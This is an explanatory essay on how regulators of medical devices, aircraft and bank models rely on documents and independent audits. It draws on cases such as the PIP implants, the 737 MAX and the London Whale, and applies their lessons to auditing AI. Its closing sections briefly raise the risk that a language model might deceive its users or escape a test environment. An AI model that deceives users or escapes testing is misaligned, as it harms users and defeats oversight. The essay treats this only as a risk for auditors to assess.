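Nobody has yet replayed the training of a frontier model, so regulators of advanced AI will have to rely largely on developers' documents for some years. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have approved products this way for decades. In both industries, investigators have examined in detail how a dangerous product was approved.

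### The file behind a medical device

A manufacturer selling a medical device in the EU has to write technical documentation under the Medical Device Regulation, in force since 2021. Annex II sets out six parts. For software that looks for tumours on chest X-rays, they might contain the following.

| Part of Annex II | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| 1. Description and specification | The purpose, the version, the intended patients, and earlier versions |
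| 2. Labels and instructions | A warning not to use the software on children |
| 3. Design and manufacturing | The stages of development, and the companies involved |
| 4. Safety and performance requirements | Each requirement, how the product meets it, and which document contains the evidence |
| 5. Benefits and risks | The harm from a missed tumour, and what the company did to make one less likely |
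| 6. Verification and validation | Software tests, and clinical evidence on how many tumours doctors found with the software |

Part 4 requires the device manufacturer to state, for each safety requirement, exactly where the evidence is. An assessor who doubts that the X-ray software works on images from older machines can turn straight to that test. Annex IV of the AI Act has no equivalent requirement.

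How much a notified body reads depends on the device's risk class. Software is in class III if a wrong result could kill a patient, and the body assesses the file for each class III device. Less dangerous diagnostic software is often in class IIa, where the body has to read the file of at least one representative device in each category. It samples more files in later years. An auditor who receives a certificate for a class IIa product should ask whether the body has read that product's file or only the file of a similar product.

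The body also audits the company's quality system at least once a year. Article 43(3) of the AI Act adds the Act's requirements to this procedure.

### Different silicone in the product

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had a certified quality system and documents describing breast implants filled with medical-grade silicone, but it filled many of the implants it sold with cheaper industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

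Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) explains that PIP had appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptured implants.

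Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her PIP implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, she argued that proper checks of business records, unannounced audits and product tests could have exposed PIP.

An auditor could have compared gel purchases with implant sales, much as one can compare a training claim with hardware hours. In a hypothetical case, a factory that sells 100,000 implants a year, each with 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes of the approved gel, the auditor should ask what filled the rest. The factory could also forge invoices, but the gel's supplier would have its own copies.

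Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the law at the time required of notified bodies. According to the CJEU's press release on *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not comply. Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) adds that the court saw protecting patients as the purpose of a notified body's role, but left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages.

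Schmitt lost in Germany later that year because the court saw no sign that TÜV Rheinland had grounds for suspicion. Some French courts ruled against the company. In 2013 a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris also found the company negligent.

A duty to act on evidence is weak if the approving body gets nearly all its evidence from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer hides fraud well, the body has no reason to investigate, and the less it checks, the less likely it is to find such a reason.

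Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the judgment left doubt over whether notified bodies had to make unannounced audits. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted two months later, removed that doubt. A notified body must now make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices to check that they match the technical documentation. It can also sample devices already on the market.

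A manufacturer that began cheating a week after one such audit might go undiscovered for almost five years. But PIP could not have used the same trick indefinitely. For the X-ray software, the audit could include running the version that hospitals use and comparing its results with those in the file.

The AI Act is less strict about periodic audits, which under its Annex VII need not be unannounced or include tests. The X-ray software must meet the stricter rules because it is also a medical device.

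### Letting inspectors read internal audits

American device law has also changed what inspectors can read. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 2 February 2026 and adopts ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems.

Under the old rule, a company could withhold its internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that inspectors now have authority to read all of them.

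Global Key Solutions' *QMSR Changes and What to Expect* explains that the FDA made the exemption so that companies would criticise themselves honestly, without fearing that inspectors would use the criticism against them. An internal auditor who expects an inspector to read the report may write "minor delay in reviewing complaints" instead of "nobody has read the complaints since June".

Inspectors have always had evidence besides those reports. According to King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection*, they could always read the results of an audit, such as a list of faults and the company's plan to fix them. They now also see what the auditors examined and whether managers ignored a warning.

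It isn't yet clear how often the FDA will use this power. Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) found that the day after the new rule took effect, the FDA's website still carried an older policy against inspectors reading such reports during routine inspections. In RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*, an official says inspectors need a reason to open these files, such as finding a failure in risk management. That seems a sensible compromise, because a company can still write frankly about small problems, and an inspector who has found a serious one can learn what managers knew about it.

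AI regulators will also have to decide whether companies can keep internal safety reviews from inspectors. The argument for secrecy is that people write less candidly when they expect an inspector to read the review. That argument is much weaker for logs, because software records the same events whether or not an inspector will read them.

### What the public learns about AI devices

People outside the FDA usually see only a summary of what the manufacturer submitted. Researchers checked the summaries of 1,012 AI devices that the FDA approved or cleared by the end of 2024 for 17 kinds of information about how the developer built and tested the model. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. More than half of the summaries included no performance figure.

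After the FDA published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021, the average score rose by 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). The principles may have helped, but other things also changed in those years. Most of the 17 items were still missing.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a separate count of 691 devices, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. No study design was reported for 46.7% of the devices, and no patient demographics for 95.5%. Only six had reported data from a randomised trial. A hospital with mostly older patients could rarely have learned from these documents whether a device worked well for that age group.

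The FDA's reviewers read a longer, confidential file, so the gaps don't show that they lacked the information. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, which often requires no clinical trial.

The largest gap in the summaries is evidence on whether patients did better, and searching elsewhere doesn't fill it. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* also looked in published papers and trial registrations, and found such evidence for three devices. For the rest, an auditor may be able to learn how well the software finds tumours but not whether finding them helped patients.

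### From requirement to code to test

Aircraft makers link claims to evidence more tightly than device makers do. Their main standard for software is DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, accepts the standard as a way to meet its rules.

Engineers first decide how bad the consequences would be if the software failed. The worse the consequences, the more objectives the developer has to meet, and the more of those objectives someone other than the author has to check.

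| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Checked independently | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with many deaths | 71 | 30 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

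The developer breaks each requirement for the system into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code from them. The developer also links each requirement to its code, tests and test results. An auditor can pick a line of code and follow the links back to find out why it exists. The auditor can also find code with no requirement, which might do something nobody asked for, and requirements with no test to show that the system meets them.

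Suppose a program is meant to push the aircraft's nose down only when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. Level A testing has to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself.

| Test | Flaps up | Autopilot off | Nose too high | Program pushes the nose down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
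| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Comparing the first test with each of the others isolates a different condition each time, so four of the eight possible combinations are enough. Ten conditions linked in the same way would need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

The program could pass all four and still be dangerous. If a broken sensor reported that the nose was too high in level flight, the program would push the nose down, as specified. An auditor following the links would find nothing missing unless an engineer had thought of that failure and written a requirement for it.

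### An outdated number on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a program much like this one, called MCAS. It moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to lower the nose. In October 2018 a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

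Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but its safety assessment for the stabiliser still gave the old figure. The stabiliser could move 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so a reader of the assessment would have concluded that MCAS had to activate seven times without correction to move it that far, when two activations were enough.

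The FAA had the new figure, because Boeing had briefed the agency's flight-test staff and sent the FAA a separate system description that included the change. Indonesian investigators concluded that the FAA's flight-control specialists may still not have known about the new figure, because the safety assessment was out of date, a conflict that comparing the two documents would have revealed.

After the second crash, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from ten aviation authorities and NASA, to review how it had certified the aircraft. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes a wider version of the same problem. Boeing had not kept its certification documents up to date as MCAS changed, and none of the documents it submitted evaluated MCAS as a whole. The documentation was so extensive and fragmented that the team found it hard to tell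 whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance.

Boeing's mistake about severity mattered as much as the outdated number. It classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise it and respond within about three seconds. A major failure is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one only once in 10 million. The lower classification let Boeing rely on a single sensor and skip the more rigorous analysis that would probably have exposed the weakness.

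Investigators estimated that these sensors failed on the MAX about once in a million hours, based on a single failure. That rate is well within the limit for major failures but ten times the limit for hazardous ones. The whole 737 fleet had 25 false stall warnings, mostly from such sensors, in over 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million, which is right at the stricter limit. Boeing could have defended the sensor's reliability with real data under either estimate, but the data could not show whether pilots would react as Boeing assumed.

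Boeing also did much of the FAA's checking. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. The JATR team accepted that this can be safe with enough oversight, but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The team also heard reports of undue pressure on the employees who made these decisions.

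The team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules on modifying an existing design. Those rules let Boeing certify the MAX as a variant of an aircraft from 1967 and reassess only the parts that a change affected, which made it easy to miss how the changes worked together. In his covering letter, the team's chairman wrote that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety".

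The team spent only two weeks reading documents at Boeing, and its terms of reference did not cover whether the MAX should fly again. Its findings are more convincing about the approval process than about what individual Boeing employees knew.

### A recorder and a repair log

The Lion Air crash also shows why aviation doesn't rely on paperwork alone. The day before the crash, an engineer in Bali replaced the aircraft's left sensor. He said the new one had passed its installation test. The company's procedures required him to record the readings, but he hadn't. He gave investigators photographs of the test display, but they determined that these showed a different aircraft.

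The flight data recorder showed that, from the first take-off after the repair, the two sensors' readings differed by 21 degrees. American investigators and Boeing then repeated the installation test with a deliberately misaligned sensor, and the sensor failed the test. A properly done test should therefore have caught the fault. But the investigators could not establish from the evidence whether the engineer had done the test properly.

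The crew of that first flight had also left the most serious symptoms out of the aircraft's log. They had cut the power to the stabiliser to regain control, and the stall warning had shaken the captain's control column throughout the flight. Neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the next crew could learn this from the log. The flight recorder had captured all of it, but nobody examined the data until after the crash.

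American rules list at least 88 parameters that a modern airliner's data recorder must capture, such as airspeed, altitude and the position of the controls. They set the range, accuracy, resolution and sampling rate for each one, and vertical acceleration must be recorded eight times a second. Article 12 of the AI Act names three purposes for a log but, for most systems, lets the provider choose which fields to record.

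A recorder's memory must also survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. After a crash in the United States, the recorders go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA. The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, and lawyers can't use its conclusions about the cause in a claim for damages. The airline and the manufacturer help with the investigation but do not choose which part of the recording the NTSB gets.

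### Two hours of audio

Even this system can lose evidence. On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 took off from Portland. The aircraft landed safely, but its cockpit voice recorder kept only the most recent two hours of sound and recorded over the blowout.

Someone had to pull a circuit breaker to cut power to the Alaska Airlines 737's cockpit voice recorder and save the audio. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described a chaotic scene in which nobody did so until a maintenance team went out at about the two-hour mark, when the recording was already gone, according to Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024). Claims Journal (2024) reported that the same thing had happened in ten NTSB investigations since 2018.

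The NTSB could still work out what had happened to the aircraft because the bolts were physically missing. It was harder to find out who had left them off. Flying reports that workers at Boeing had put the door plug back without the bolts or the proper documentation. Security video from the factory had also been overwritten. The best evidence was a photograph that Boeing employees had texted each other, which showed the plug in place and no bolts in three visible positions. An auditor who asked only for the official maintenance records would have found no sign that anyone had opened the plug.

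In its final report on the accident, the NTSB (2025) called for better airline procedures and for 25-hour recorders on new and existing aircraft. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production*, a rule from February 2026, raised the minimum recording time for new aircraft from two hours to 25. It applies to large airliners built since 16 May 2025, according to an FAA notice. A 2024 law also requires airlines to replace the recorders in existing aircraft by 2030 (PolicyRisk, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production*, 2026).

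Pilots' unions objected that longer recordings would invade their members' privacy and make misuse more likely. Existing law partly addresses this, since the NTSB can't publish the audio, only a transcript of relevant passages, and the FAA can't use a recording to penalise a pilot. Recruiters might likewise be more willing to have their use of a hiring tool logged if their employer could use the logs to investigate the tool but not to discipline them.

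The right retention period depends on how long it takes to discover a problem. A plane crash is usually obvious at once, so 25 hours may be enough if someone stops the recorder, but an applicant may not suspect discrimination for months. AI providers can use software to copy the relevant log automatically when a complaint arrives, so they don't have to rely on a person to pull a circuit breaker.

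### What carries over to AI

Relying on documents about the design process is easier to justify in aviation than in most AI development. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10 million hours, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without one. The entire MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the first crash, so no practical test programme could have been long enough. If a hiring tool processes 300 CVs without skipping any, that is enough to show with the same confidence that it skips fewer than about 1% of CVs, so its vendor can't claim that testing is impossible.

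Developers of the most powerful models are closer to the aircraft maker's position. A few thousand test conversations provide little evidence about a catastrophe that might occur once in a billion. But aircraft engineers can break a wing or a sensor down into parts with known failure rates and combine those rates. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a language model might deceive its users or escape a test environment, so a developer's low risk estimate deserves much less trust than an aircraft maker's.

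DO-178C's links from requirements to code also lose most of their usefulness in a neural network. An engineer can explain why a line of ordinary code exists, but no engineer individually chose the billions of parameters in a trained model. Code coverage doesn't help either, because scoring a single CV may run almost every line of the program, whatever the model has learned. The standards organisations SAE (United States) and EUROCAE (Europe) formed a joint group in 2019 to develop separate guidance for machine learning in aircraft.

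The method still works for everything around the model. A hiring vendor could link the requirement "read the whole CV" to the code that loads the file, to a test with a 40-page CV, and to that test's result for version 3.4. It could also link a limit on the gap in error rates between age groups to the test data and the score. Either link would have made the 280 missing test results in the earlier example hard to overlook.

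Classifying software by the severity of its failures is useful for a tool with one job. It is much harder for a general-purpose model, which might write a birthday message for one customer and run a refund system for another. An auditor would have to classify each use, and the MAX shows how much can go wrong when the first classification is too low. The assumption about human behaviour is worth checking first, because a hiring tool's file may rely on recruiters to notice errors, just as Boeing's relied on pilots to respond to a malfunction.

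Aircraft designs also stay fixed for years, while a vendor of hiring software might change its model every month. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical AI by letting a manufacturer submit a plan of future changes for approval, with the tests each must pass. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. This works for retraining the X-ray software on more images of the same kind. It would not cover an unforeseen change, and the auditor would still need a list of every document the change affects. On the MAX, that list should have included the stabiliser's safety assessment.

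The largest difference is who investigates afterwards. OpenAI agreed on the dates and questions with the outside researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face, and it could remove material from their report. An airline can't do either after a crash. An AI log as detailed as a flight recorder's would be much less useful if the company that made it could still decide who reads it.

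## Bank model documentation and independent validation

Device and aircraft makers submit their files to an outside body for approval. American banks normally approve their own models, but for 15 years regulators expected them to have each model tested by people who had not built it. Federal examiners could then read the results in the bank's internal files.

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate what a security is worth and how much they could lose in a bad week. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It describes how a model can do damage by calculating wrongly, and how even a sound model can do damage if the bank uses it for something it doesn't suit.

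### The inventory, the document and the validator

SR 11-7 called for each bank to keep an inventory of the models it was using, developing or had recently retired. An entry would describe the model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, name the people responsible for it, and give the dates of past and planned validations. An auditor can choose models to examine from such a list, but has to look elsewhere for models the bank left off. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* warns that state examiners may request software and vendor lists even from a bank that reports using no AI, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update.

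Banks also had to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, its limits and its main assumptions. The regulators recognised that developers who know a model well may see little point in writing this down, so they told banks to give developers incentives to do it.

Validators generally had to be people who had not built the model, did not use it, and had no stake in the result. The regulators wanted them to provide "effective challenge", meaning criticism that leads to changes. Validators need incentives, competence and influence to do this. A validator whose bonus depends on the trading desk's profits has little incentive to find faults in the desk's model. One who finds a serious fault but can't delay the model's launch lacks influence.

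Most validators work for the bank, so they are less independent than an outside auditor. But they can see the code and data, which outside auditors of AI systems often can't.

### Validating a loan model

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates how likely a small business is to default on a loan. The validator first reviews the model's concept and data. According to the development document, the bank built the model from 60,000 past loans, only 900 of them to farms, and plans to use it for farm loans too. The validator can spot this shortage of farm data just by reading the document.

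The document may also claim that the model is stable. To check, the validator makes small changes to the inputs. If raising a firm's yearly sales from $200,000 to $201,000 moves its estimated risk from 3% to 9%, something is wrong with the model.

The validator next checks whether the code does what the document describes. SR 11-7 called for banks to verify this but did not prescribe a method. One thorough way is to rebuild the model from the document and run 5,000 applications through both versions. If 60 results differ, the original code might be treating blank answers as zeros. If the validator can't rebuild the model, the document is probably not detailed enough.

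The validator can also compare the model with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's scores. A large difference is a reason to investigate, though the error may be in the benchmark. The Federal Reserve and OCC cautioned that a close match could make a bank too confident in its model. Two models built from the same flawed data might well agree.

Once enough loans have been repaid or have defaulted, the bank can compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose the model predicted that 300 of 10,000 borrowers would default, and 420 did. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But a recession can make many borrowers default together, so the validator has to find out why defaults exceeded the prediction before concluding that the model is at fault. Even then, the model might still rank borrowers correctly by risk, in which case recalibrating it could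 be enough.

This comparison, called back-testing, has to use a period that the developers did not use to build the model. SR 11-7 did not accept a test on data held out during development as a substitute, because held-out data usually comes from the same years as the data used to build the model and would not show how the model performs under new conditions.

Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model, and SR 11-7 called for a review at least once a year. The bank should also track how often loan officers override the model. If they do so often, or their decisions are consistently better than the model's, the model probably needs revising.

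A bank that buys a model may not get to see the code. SR 11-7 told such banks to ask the vendor for evidence of how it developed and tested the product, and to rely more on benchmarks and on testing how the model responds to different inputs. The banks also had to check the model against their own outcomes. An employer could use the same methods to check a hiring tool it buys.

### The London Whale

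JPMorgan Chase approved a faulty model nine months after the regulators issued SR 11-7. In 2012, traders in its London office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The trades were so large that the press called one of the traders the "London Whale". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the main public investigation, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in 2013.

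The model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. If the 95% VaR is $66 million, the bank should lose more than that on only about one trading day in 20. Banks set limits on VaR, so a model that produces lower figures lets traders take more risk.

In January 2012, the London traders' unit was over its limit. The bank's model reviewers then approved a new model, which cut the unit's value at risk (VaR) from $132 million to $66 million.

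JPMorgan's task force examined the model's approval a year later. Staff had been running the model on spreadsheets, manually copying and pasting data between them. The reviewers knew this and described the process as error-prone. They approved the model with a plan to automate the process, but nobody checked whether the automation had happened. The task force also found that the reviewers had required only limited back-testing, and that pressure to finish quickly may have affected their work.

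After the bank had stopped using the model, staff found a mistake in a formula. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, for example, the formula would give a change of about 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The mistake halved every change it affected, so the market looked calmer than it was. The task force could not say exactly how much this had lowered the VaR.

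The modeller had intended to use the average, so a validator who read only the design would have seen nothing wrong. Recalculating a few rates by hand would have exposed the mistake. Back-testing could also have exposed it if it made the VaR much too low. Losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR on 12 or 13 of 250 trading days. If the estimate is half what it should be, and daily results follow a bell curve, losses would exceed it on about 51 days.

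ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors* reports that in February 2012 another of the bank's risk measures projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion, and that a key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The measure covered a much longer period than a day, so it was not a direct benchmark for VaR, but a projected loss that large deserved an investigation.

Better records would not have solved the whole problem. Staff routinely reported the portfolio's breaches of its risk limits to managers, who largely ignored the breaches or raised the limit, according to a passage from the Senate report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). The Senate investigators also criticised the OCC for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013).

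Accounts differ on why the bank adopted the model. Naked Capitalism called the adoption part of a cover-up of the breaches, while GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's task force blamed operational errors. An independent recalculation would have been useful either way, because it doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

### What replaced SR 11-7

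On 17 April 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it | A two-sentence paragraph on why adequate documentation helps |
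| Inventory | Banks should keep one | A common industry practice |
| Validators | Generally not involved in building or using the model | Independent enough to stay objective |
| Review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Spreadsheets | Particularly prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet is not a "model" |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |
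| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Failure to follow the guidance | No explicit statement | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The change in the last row is smaller than it looks. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that SR 11-7 was never formally binding, but its references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure how examiners would treat a departure from it. Under SR 26-2, regulators can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

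The change to the documentation guidance could matter more to an auditor. SR 26-2 still describes validators assessing and documenting a model's design, but it no longer calls for documentation that people unfamiliar with the model can understand. A bank could follow the guidance while keeping notes that only its own modellers understand.

The exclusion of simple spreadsheets would probably not have exempted JPMorgan's VaR model, which used statistical methods. It could exempt a separate spreadsheet that only prepares numbers for a model, although a mistake there could do as much damage.

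The agencies attributed the revision to their experience as supervisors, feedback from the industry, and advances in modelling. They wanted banks to concentrate on the models that matter most. They left out generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to apply their general risk management to it.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, accepts that SR 11-7 fitted large language models poorly and was slowing their use. It objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work on one task, one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input, and SR 26-2 does not settle who is responsible for the result.

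By contrast, Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Both arguments can be right, because an examiner may have the power to ask for a test even when the bank has no agreed standard for doing one.

### What examiners ask about AI

In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described this request as planned, and there was no public sign of it by the end of November. The FDIC published a request that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows it concerned examinations of banks' information technology.

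Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported in October that American regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit their AI agents' decisions.

On 4 November, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of generative and agentic AI. ("Super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for AI.) National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists among its considerations keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or a vendor can change it.

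The framework partly addresses the critics' objections by giving examiners specific questions to ask about agents. But it creates no new requirements for banks, so a bank with poor logs could not breach the framework itself. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) took a different approach in SS1/23, a statement of principles published in 2023 and in force since May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The statement keeps independent validation as one of its five principles, and the PRA expects each bank to make a senior manager accountable for model risk. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, which makes it easier to apply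 to a language model. Documentation should let an independent expert understand the model and reproduce its results, a more demanding standard than SR 11-7's. Like the American guidance, SS1/23 sets out supervisors' expectations and is not a binding rule.

### Did validation reduce losses?

American Banker credits SR 11-7 with protecting economic stability for 15 years but doesn't measure the losses it prevented. There is little public evidence either way, because a rejected model causes no losses to count and examiners' findings are normally confidential. In the London Whale case, a bank with independent reviewers still approved a bad model, but that case can't show how many bad models reviewers at other banks rejected.

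The FDIC adopted SR 11-7 only in 2017, six years after the other two regulators. In principle, a researcher could compare FDIC-supervised banks with similar banks under the other two regulators and see whose models predicted defaults more accurately. The comparison would require the banks' predictions as well as their losses, and banks rarely publish their predictions. Regulators could collect both now and find out whether banks that stop annual reviews under SR 26-2 begin to predict defaults less accurately than banks that keep them.
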